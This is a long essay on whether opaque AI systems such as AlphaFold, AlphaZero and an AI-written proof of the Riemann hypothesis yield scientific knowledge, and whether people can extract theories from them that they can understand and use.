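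AlphaFold's weights come from measurements of real proteins, which in a sense connects it physically to those proteins, but not to the one whose shape it is predicting.

Even with a physical instrument, people argued about new uses. Galileo could show that the telescope worked by pointing it at distant ships and buildings, which people could later inspect up close, but nobody could inspect Jupiter that way. In 1610 Martin Horky, a student in Bologna, complained to Johannes Kepler that the telescope worked wonderfully on Earth but deceived people about the heavens. Other astronomers soon saw Jupiter's moons through other telescopes. Light from a planet should also pass through a lens in the same way as light from a ship, which was a good reason to expect the telescope to work on Jupiter. AlphaFold's success on natural proteins is not as good a reason to expect it to handle altered ones correctly,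 and the experiments with altered binding pockets suggest that it often doesn't.

In Duede's view, computer simulations are another kind of instrument, but a neural network doesn't meet the standard for those either, because nobody knows which principles, if any, it implements.

A network isn't much like an expert either. Scientists who make a claim have to give their evidence and explain how it supports the claim, so that others can judge both. Duede is willing to suppose that a network has reasons too, but nobody can examine them. Some software tools estimate how small changes to the input would change the output, which lets people guess what the network was responding to. That is like trying to work out a colleague's reasons from how they would have answered other questions.

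Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on these networks, but the justification would have to be of a new kind. It might come from experiments on the networks themselves, like the ones with altered pockets. If the justification is new, experts and instruments aren't much of a precedent for it.

### Can developers answer for a system they don't understand?

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, thinks Koskinen asks too much of developers. Taking responsibility for a system might mean understanding everything that leads to its outputs, or it might mean designing, monitoring and controlling the system so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably, which developers can do. Parents are responsible for the damage a three-year-old causes, although nobody understands the child's brain. Researchers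 don't fully understand their own minds either, so if responsibility required full understanding, they could not take responsibility for their own conclusions.

The example of the child shows only that people can be liable for something they don't understand. Parents who pay for a window their child broke aren't vouching for what the child says. Koskinen similarly replied in 2024 that developers may be morally and legally responsible for an opaque tool but still unable to take *informed* responsibility for its results.

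The point about researchers' minds is more serious. Koskinen answers that science doesn't accept what goes on in a researcher's mind as a justification. Pauli may not have known how he came to think of using the axis vector for hydrogen, but other physicists could still check the derivation. When a claim comes from an opaque network, there may be no separate justification to check.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, responds with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. The radiologist can point to deposits called amyloid plaques, describe years of training on similar scans and cite a record of accurate diagnoses. Software can provide something similar for a network by highlighting the parts of the image that affected its answer and reporting its training and accuracy. Developers can test the highlighting by covering up those parts.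 If the network then does much worse, the parts probably mattered. Some uncertainty remains, but Peters thinks trust comes in degrees and is never complete even for human scientists.

The training and the record of accuracy seem comparable, but pointing to the plaques is different. Doctors already know that these plaques are a sign of Alzheimer's, so a second radiologist can judge whether they support the diagnosis, even if something else influenced the first one. If a network discovered a new sign of the disease, the highlighting might show where it was but not why it was a sign. Peters's comparison therefore works best where AI does what human experts can already do, and worst for a machine-only theory.

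Peters also recommends using transparent models where possible, since they often perform just as well. That is good advice for many tables of data with meaningful columns, but no simple formula yet predicts protein shapes as well as AlphaFold does.

### Is it enough that the system is reliable?

Ortmann's *Of Opaque Oracles* (2025) uses AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. In Ortmann's view, scientists can rely on an opaque system without trusting anyone who understands it. They need good experimental evidence that it is reliable in a given context, from trustworthy researchers who tested it properly. For AlphaFold, those researchers are the assessors in the CASP competition, who can measure how often it is right without knowing how it works.

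This is a good answer to Koskinen for ordinary proteins. It even satisfies Hardwig, because the chain of authority ends with assessors who have the evidence, namely the test results. But an assessor who knows only the results can't tell whether a new kind of protein falls within the context the tests covered, though someone who understood the system often could.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, offer a more general theory called computational reliabilism. It builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Durán and Formanek wrote about computer simulations, and list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

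- People have checked that the program does its calculations correctly and that its results match measurements.
- The results stay much the same when people vary the model's assumptions.
- Similar methods have a record of success and failure.
- Experts in the subject have used their knowledge to build and judge the simulation.

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and stresses that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". A system is reliable only if it tends to give true results over an appropriate range of cases. Evidence for this includes the system's technical performance, how well it fits with established science, and whether it survives debate among scientists.

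Durán's main example shows why good performance isn't enough to make a network reliable. In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, used about 1,850 identity photos to train a network to tell criminals from other people by their faces. The network was right about 95 per cent of the time. When they assigned the labels at random and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had not just memorised which photo had which label. But whether someone is a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, and nothing in criminology supports inferring it from the shape of someone's mouth. Durán concludes that the network was unreliable for this purpose.

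People can see that something is wrong with Wu and Zhang's network because they know about crime from other sources. In a field where AI systems had gone far beyond human theories, people might have no such knowledge. With only the test scores, they would find it much harder to tell a real discovery from a similarly flawed network. Computational reliabilism therefore gives good reasons to rely on opaque systems in subjects people know well, but much weaker reasons to rely on a machine-only theory.

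### The AlphaFold trilemma

In *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, a preprint from 2024, Daria Zakharova takes a bolder approach and argues that science can contain knowledge that no human has. Zakharova starts with three claims that seem plausible separately but can't all be true:

- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- If nobody has confirmed a prediction, it is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
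- Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

Zakharova accepts that AlphaFold's untested predictions are knowledge, and that to be knowledge they must follow from some principle that science knows. No human knows a general principle of protein folding. On Zakharova's view, AlphaFold has implicitly grasped such a principle, and science knows it although no scientist does.

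**Does AlphaFold produce knowledge?** Biologists take its predicted structures from a database and use them, usually without testing them first. Zakharova argues that science has long treated some unconfirmed predictions as knowledge, such as the 1846 prediction of Neptune from irregularities in the motion of Uranus. But Urbain Le Verrier, who made that prediction, later used similar reasoning to predict a planet inside Mercury's orbit that doesn't exist, which is a reason to wait for confirmation before counting a prediction as knowledge. Tech Policy Press' *The Silicon Illusion* objects that checking even one of AlphaFold's structures can take years, so most of them will never be confirmed.

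One could instead call AlphaFold's predictions good hypotheses. Zakharova thinks this would change only the name, since biologists in practice treat them like measured structures. That isn't quite true, because the predictions come with confidence scores and drug researchers still run laboratory tests on the molecules they design.

**Does an unconfirmed prediction need a known principle behind it?** Zakharova compares AlphaFold's record to the odds in a lottery. People who know that only one ticket in a million wins still don't know that their own ticket will lose. Similarly, knowing that AlphaFold is usually right isn't enough to know the shape of a particular protein. By contrast, Zakharova thinks science knew about black holes decades before anyone had direct evidence of them, because general relativity implied them and had passed many other tests.

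The lottery comparison is weaker than it looks because the odds are the same for every ticket, including the winning one, whereas AlphaFold's prediction depends on the protein's sequence. A critic could therefore count a prediction as knowledge if a well-tested method produced it from enough data. Zakharova replies that this only restates AlphaFold's reliability. But reliability within tested limits was also most of what people had to go on with litmus, and it seems odd to deny that they knew which liquids were acids.

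**Can scientific knowledge be strongly opaque?** One objection is that if a sealed box fell from the sky, it would be absurd to say that science already knew what was written inside. Zakharova replies with the philosopher Alexander Bird's theory that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social institution, not to individual minds. A reviewed textbook in a library can contain scientific knowledge even if nobody currently has it in mind. In Zakharova's summary, Bird sets three conditions for such knowledge. It must consist of claims that something is the case, science must have ways to filter out false claims, and people or institutions must be able to use the claims for decisions or further research.

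AlphaFold's predictions meet these conditions fairly well. They are claims about protein shapes, researchers test samples of them, and other scientists use them. The supposed principle of folding meets the conditions much less well. Nobody can state it, so nobody can review it, and other scientists can't use it except by running AlphaFold. Zakharova answers that the principle still influences decisions through the predictions. But if it were slightly wrong, nobody could correct it the way a reader can correct a mistake in a library book. Bird himself says that knowledge comes to play its social role mainly through access.

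Zakharova's argument also requires AlphaFold to contain a general principle of folding. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) provide some support in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI*. Philosophers have often argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't roughly true, and Rowbottom and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to AI systems such as AlphaFold 2. But AlphaFold's heavy dependence on related proteins is a more mundane explanation for much of its success. Zakharova leaves whether AlphaFold uses shortcuts to another investigation, although the argument depends on the answer. If AlphaFold mostly matches new proteins to familiar patterns, there may be no such principle for science to know.

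Of the three claims, the demand for a known principle seems the easiest to give up. People can then say they know many protein shapes because a well-tested predictor found them, without saying that science knows a principle nobody can state. Zakharova's own solution also offers little support for the precedent argument. Zakharova writes that if AI makes strongly opaque scientific knowledge possible, it is "something without any obvious precedent".

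### Could several AI systems replace independent experts?

When Euler used Mercury to argue against Clairaut's new law of gravity, Clairaut could consider the objection because Euler had given a reason. A user who merely distrusts an opaque system has no such reason to give.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) discusses the view that when an AI system is demonstrably better than its user, its answer should replace the user's own reasons rather than add to them. This may be sensible for one user with one question, but if all the specialists in a field do it, nobody will be in a position to notice when the system is wrong. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* argues that in research, somebody very skilled has to check an answer that arrives without its steps. People may lose such skills if they stop using them. *Artificial intelligence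 and illusions of understanding in scientific research* warns that some of AI's risks to knowledge will be much harder to address once scientists have built the tools deeply into their work.

One substitute is to build several AI systems separately and see whether they agree. This helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose three systems are each wrong about 5 per cent of proteins. If their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong about only one protein in 8,000. But if half of each system's errors come from a shared cause, such as a gap in the data they all learned from, all three will be wrong about roughly one in 40. Adding 20 more systems with the same gap would hardly lower that rate.

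AI programs trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer. AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs came from different groups, but all learned from the same public archive of protein structures. In one experiment with altered binding pockets, all four still placed ATP in a pocket that should no longer have held it.

Human experts can share mistakes too, as Clairaut, Euler and d'Alembert did when calculating the motion of the Moon's apogee. But they knew what they had left out, so they could go back and calculate it.

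Disagreement between AI systems may be more useful than agreement. Duede notes that networks with equally good test scores can behave very differently in use. This is a problem for anyone who relies on only one network, but differences among several can serve as a warning. In the test with bulky amino acids, for example, the four programs split two against two. A chemist who saw this would know not to rely on any program without a further test. But the disagreement wouldn't show which program was closer to the truth, and the chemist couldn't settle it by examining the reasons behind each result. Separate proof checkers are easier to compare, because people can look up the rules each is supposed to follow.

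A second opinion is worth more if it comes from a method that works differently. Only a conventional physical simulation exposed the error about ATP that the four networks shared. The European weather centre still runs its physics-based model alongside its neural network. If their forecasts of a storm differ, meteorologists can at least examine how the physics-based model produced its forecast. This works only as long as somebody runs and understands the older model, and the more often the neural network is more accurate, the harder it will be to justify paying for the older one.

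## Can a machine's theory be turned into one that people can use?

A defender of the precedent argument can also concede that nobody understands some machine-made theories yet, but argue that people may eventually extract something from them that they can use without the machine. Physicists used Schrödinger's wave equation for some months before Born worked out that it gives probabilities, and machine-only theories may be at a similar stage. People have tried to extract usable ideas from machines in chess, physics and mathematics with some success, though mostly where they already knew the underlying rules or laws.

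### Michie's human window

In the early 1980s the British AI researcher Donald Michie pointed out that a program can play a chess ending well in two ways. It can look up the best move in a table of every position, which takes a vast memory and almost no calculation, or it can store only the rules and search through millions of continuations before each move. People can do neither, and they can follow a program only if it uses moderate amounts of memory and calculation. Michie called this range the human window. Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, take the human window as a hint about what a machine's representations must be like to count as equivalent to human thought.

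In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson finished a table for the chess ending in which a king and two bishops play against a king and a knight. There are about 230 million ways to place the five pieces. Players had long believed that the side with the knight could often draw, but the table showed that the side with the bishops nearly always wins, though it can take 66 moves. Michie arranged for John Roycroft, an endgame expert, to study with the table, which could give him the best move in any position. Roycroft still did not master the ending. The table was correct, but it contained only answers, with no ideas to connect them.

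In 1988 Michie proposed judging learning programs partly by what they do for people. His most demanding criterion requires a program to teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the same data by themselves. In 2021 Lun Ai, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues tested this with simple two-player games. People who received a machine-learned strategy did better than people who learned alone if the strategy was easy enough to carry out, but worse if it was too complex.

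### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that the system still came to represent many of the concepts human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for concepts that human players do not have.

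AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. Before it moves, it explores many lines of play, chooses one and rejects the others. Schut and colleagues searched for a second list, the concept, that distinguishes chosen lines from rejected ones. Multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results gives a position's score, which must be higher along the chosen line. If AlphaZero's numbers are (3, 1, 5) in the chosen line and (1, 4, 5) in the rejected one, the concept (1, 0, 0) works because it scores the chosen line 3 and the rejected one 1. The search favoured concepts made mostly of zeros, to keep them simple.

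A concept then passed only if another AI agent improved faster after seeing positions that illustrated it, and if the concept contained information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

In one of the resulting positions, White's queen and rooks are attacking an exposed black king. Most players would capture with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead pulls the queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

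Four of the world's best grandmasters, including former and current world champions, tried to solve such positions. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, with part of its search as an explanation, and had a fixed amount of time to learn each concept. Finally, they tried again on new positions. According to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, all four found AlphaZero's moves more often the second time.

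This comes close to Michie's test, but the study had only four players, and comparing them with their own earlier scores does not show how much they would have improved through practice alone. The selection of concepts is a bigger limitation, because Schut and colleagues only looked for concepts that fit the simple multiply-and-add form, and kept only those that another program could learn from examples. So people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but the study doesn't show whether they can learn most of them or only a small share.

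The grandmasters also learned the concepts without anyone stating them. Schut and colleagues say the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying, and their best label for the retreating queen is roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". A player can win games without a fuller description, but a biologist who had picked up a similar knack for guessing protein shapes would have trouble explaining to a colleague why a particular guess was right.

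### Experiments that took weeks to understand

Physicists have had more luck putting machine discoveries into words. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe programs from Mario Krenn's group that design experiments in quantum optics. Some of the designs do things that no human physicist had found a way to do, and laboratories have built a number of them. In 2017, one led to a new way of entangling photons, which means linking them so that their measurements agree in ways classical physics cannot explain. Researchers usually took weeks to understand a design.

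Around 2019 the group started looking for a way to shorten this. Their target was De Regt's criterion of seeing a theory's consequences without exact calculation. In 2021 they introduced Theseus, a program that designs experiments as drawings of points and lines. Each point is a detector, and each line is a crystal that can send one photon to the detector at each end.

Suppose a drawing has four detectors, a, b, c and d, joined by lines ab, cd, ac and bd, where each line represents a crystal that can send one photon to each of the two detectors it joins. All four detectors fire together only if ab and cd both emit a pair, or ac and bd both do. If ab and cd make horizontally polarised photons, ac and bd make vertically polarised ones, and nobody can tell which two crystals emitted the photons, then the four photons are entangled and will turn out all horizontal or all vertical. A physicist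 can see this from the drawing. There are 24 possible lines (six pairs of detectors, with two polarisations at each end), but four are enough, and Theseus removes the unnecessary ones as part of its search.

Krenn and Champion report that they could usually understand these designs immediately. In one case they saw why a design worked for photons with two possible states and extended it themselves to photons with more than two. They were applying a machine's idea to a new case, which people mostly can't do with AlphaFold.

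Larger designs have been harder to understand. In 2025 Krenn, Rana Adhikari and a colleague published 50 computer-generated designs for gravitational-wave detectors, which pick up tiny ripples in space from colliding stars and black holes. Adhikari's group had spent months working out why the software had added an extra ring, several kilometres long, for the light to circulate in. The ring apparently relied on an idea for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier and nobody had tried.

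Krenn and Champion believe that whenever a machine solves a problem people cannot, the solution "must contain new ideas and tricks that humans can learn from". Roycroft's experience is a reason to doubt that this is always true, because a solution can also consist of a great many small choices that happen to work well together. Krenn's programs also had the advantage of searching for arrangements of lasers, crystals and mirrors whose behaviour physicists can already calculate. The physicists had to understand a clever use of their own theory, which is easier than understanding a new one.

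### From a network to a formula

Symbolic regression can in principle extract a new law. A program tries formulas built from a fixed set of variables and operations, keeps those that fit best for their length, and makes new ones by altering and combining them. Researchers can fit the formulas to a trained network's behavior instead of to raw data.

In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a neural network on 30 years of positions of the Sun, the planets and their larger moons. They designed one part of the network to calculate the force between each pair of bodies. A search for a formula that matched this part's output found Newton's law of gravity. The network also learned the bodies' masses, which it had not been given.

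Much of this success came from the network's design. The acceleration of Mars depends on the position of everything else in the solar system, and a search through formulas with that many variables would be hopeless. Lemos and colleagues reserved part of their network for the force between two bodies, which depends only on their masses and the distance between them. They also assumed that force is mass times acceleration, that every force has an equal and opposite one, and that the laws are the same in every place and direction. These assumptions make up most of Newton's mechanics apart from gravity. Vafa and colleagues used a network with no part reserved for forces, and the same kind of search produced five wrong laws.

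Even with a well-designed network, somebody has to choose the variables and operations, and the search for a formula can't return one that needs any others. The search also favors short formulas, so it will return a short one even if no short formula is correct.

A short formula is often a cruder version of the network, but it can be more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of data, where people most need to know whether to trust a prediction. In 2020 Miles Cranmer and colleagues used the method on simulations of dark matter, where nobody knew the right formula in advance. Their formula was less accurate than the network on the kinds of data used in training, but more accurate on kinds they had kept out. The network had presumably learned some peculiarities of its training data that the formula was too short to include.

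If people use the formula in place of the network, it only has to be true of the world, and they can test it like any other theory. If they keep using the network because it is more accurate, the formula also has to be true of the network. It then supports only the part of each prediction that it reproduces, and the network's extra accuracy remains unexplained.

### Digesting the Riemann proof

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, divides solving a mathematical problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and incorporating it into the standard theory of the field. By the last stage, people have usually replaced the first proof with a better one and connected it with neighbouring results. AI has mostly sped up the first two stages. Tao thinks that a proof nobody can properly explain is incomplete,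 even after formal verification, and suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk about it.

Three months after Tao's essay, the Riemann proof became the most extreme case so far. Most of its 17 million lines were unnecessary. Landymore reports that Alpöge made the proof long partly for fun and expected most of it to be superfluous. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the 76,000-line version proves exactly the same theorems and passed all six checkers. At ten seconds a line, a person could read the 300,000-line version in five months, compared with 24 years for the original.

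*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) suggests that this is typical. A proof is shorter if it establishes a fact once and refers back to it instead of repeating the argument every time. By Aryal's measure, AI-written formal proofs achieve about 31 per cent of the shortening available to them, compared with 73 per cent for Lean's human-written library. A long AI proof is therefore poor evidence that the underlying argument is long.

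People also know the general plan of the Riemann proof. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the proof first sets an upper bound on certain weighted sums over the primes, over very long stretches of numbers. If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than ½, these sums would have to exceed the bound somewhere, so there are no such zeros. A long-known symmetry of the zeta function then rules out nontrivial zeros with real part less than ½, which leaves only the zeros that the hypothesis allows.

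Nearly all the difficulty is in the ceiling. The proof builds it from chains of operations called theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. For primes up to about x, a chain has roughly √x links, or about a thousand when x is 1,000,000. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has written a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen statements in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code shows that the inequality holds, but a reader who wants to know why has to wait for somebody to write the remaining proofs.

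In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) lists other attempts, including a 73-page account in which Jimmie Adriazola states exactly which steps he takes on trust. McBurnett also quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who said four days after the announcement, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". On 4 December the Clay Mathematics Institute made a similar point, calling the announcement historic and the road to "rigorous human understanding" arduous.

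The method has already been useful elsewhere, though. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended it to a more general form of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, provided three published theorems are correct. AI did much of the work in all these projects, so Axiom's extension is better evidence that machines can apply the proof to new cases than that people can.

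### Who checks the translator?

Rubinstein wrote the guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and Claude drafted Adriazola's account under Adriazola's direction. When the original proof is too long for people to read, an AI system will often have to write the explanation too, and that explanation may be wrong.

A kernel can confirm that Lean code proves a theorem, but not that an English explanation describes the code correctly or picks out the steps that matter. Tao finds that AI systems often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past, or even obscure, the novel ones. He also worries about explanations that are too smooth. When human authors struggle with a step, they usually leave signs of it in the text, perhaps an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, so readers learn where to slow down.

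Still, people can check a 265-page explanation, because they can read it. An explanation that lists its own gaps, as Rubinstein's and Adriazola's do, is also much less dangerous than one that hides them. And AI systems can help people find errors in human writing. On the day Alpöge announced a working proof that mathematicians couldn't yet read, news also came of a readable 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated Masullo's proof into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the proof fails because the whole argument rests on one step that is equivalent to the hypothesis.

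Outside mathematics, no proof-checking kernel can settle whether the original theory is right, and an AI system could easily produce a plausible but false explanation of why AlphaFold predicts a certain shape. Michie's criterion suggests testing whether people who have learned the explanation can say what the network will predict for an unusual protein without running it. Laboratory experiments can then show whether the network and the explanation are right. The grandmasters passed a similar test when they found AlphaZero's moves in positions they had not seen.

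### Results that arrive faster than people can read

Even good translations take time. If it takes three weeks to understand one computer-designed experiment, a single group would need almost three years to understand 50, and the software would keep designing more in the meantime. Tao expects mathematics to move from a scarcity of proofs to an abundance, in which unverified proofs, unexplained proofs and unrefereed papers all pile up. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) raises the same concern about formal libraries that AI agents maintain. Such a library handles the checking, but it grows faster than anyone can read it, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a community to know a result that none of its members has read.

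People don't need to understand every result. Most of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October will probably interest only a few specialists. Several explainers of the Riemann proof appeared within a week, and AI has so far sped up explaining as well as proving. Heidari and Mohseni suggest labelling findings that are verified but not yet understood, and giving priority to explaining them. Doctors were right to use general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it worked.

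But Heidari and Mohseni say understanding also includes a community keeping its skills without depending on a particular AI system. Lost skills are harder to recover later. Tao notes that today's AI systems learned from theories that mathematicians had spent centuries rebuilding and simplifying. If people stop doing this work for a generation, few may be left who can tell a good simplification from a bad one.

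Quantum mechanics also differs in that physicists could calculate with it while they waited for an interpretation, and this helped Born find one. People waiting for a translation of a machine-only theory can only run the machine and experiment on it. These experiments have taught them a fair amount, but an explanation that someone may find in ten years doesn't help a forecaster who has to use the network today.

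### Might some theories have no short version?

Defenders of the reply assume that a short enough theory exists, but critics can answer that some successful theories may just be long. Suppose a theory has to give the right yes-or-no answer to each of n questions. There are 2ⁿ possible lists of answers, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter than the list. So fewer than one list in 1,000 can be shortened by more than ten bits.

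A network that predicts cases it has never seen must have found some regularity in nature. But the rule that describes this regularity can be much shorter than the data and still be far too long for a person to use. For example, a rule with ten million separate parts would be much shorter than a list of ten billion measurements.

*Xeno-Interpretability* makes a related argument about concepts, which is that people could never describe most properties of an idealised network's internal states because there are more possible properties than finite descriptions. This is true but doesn't settle much, because the same holds for the possible positions of a ball on a table. A real network is also a finite file, which is itself a finite description of the network. The paper accepts that only experiments can show whether trained networks use distinctions that people have no concept for. It adds that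 researchers might locate such a distinction, switch it on and off and measure its effects without being able to say what it represents.

The chess ending of two bishops against a knight is probably the critics' best evidence. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet more than forty years after Thompson's table, nobody seems to have found a short set of instructions for playing that ending perfectly. Proteins may be similar. The physics of atoms is compact, but AlphaFold gets much of its accuracy from the record of evolution, and some of what it has learned may amount to a catalogue of protein families. A catalogue can't be reduced to a short version either, but people can still understand it one entry at a time, as they do a dictionary, provided that somebody can find the entries.

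On the other hand, the Riemann proof shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days, and Liu and colleagues found familiar physics inside orbit networks that had looked opaque. Both cases show how easily people can mistake a bad description for a complicated subject. But there was reason to expect a shorter description in each case, since Alpöge had not tried to be brief and Newton had already found the law.

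Researchers could look for more direct evidence by adding terms to a formula and plotting its accuracy against its length. There is a short version if a few terms come close to matching the network on new cases. If accuracy is still rising slowly after hundreds of terms, there may not be one, at least in those variables, though a new variable can shorten a description drastically. Until 1885, for example, the wavelengths of hydrogen were a list of measurements, and nobody looking at the list could have known that one line of arithmetic would replace it.
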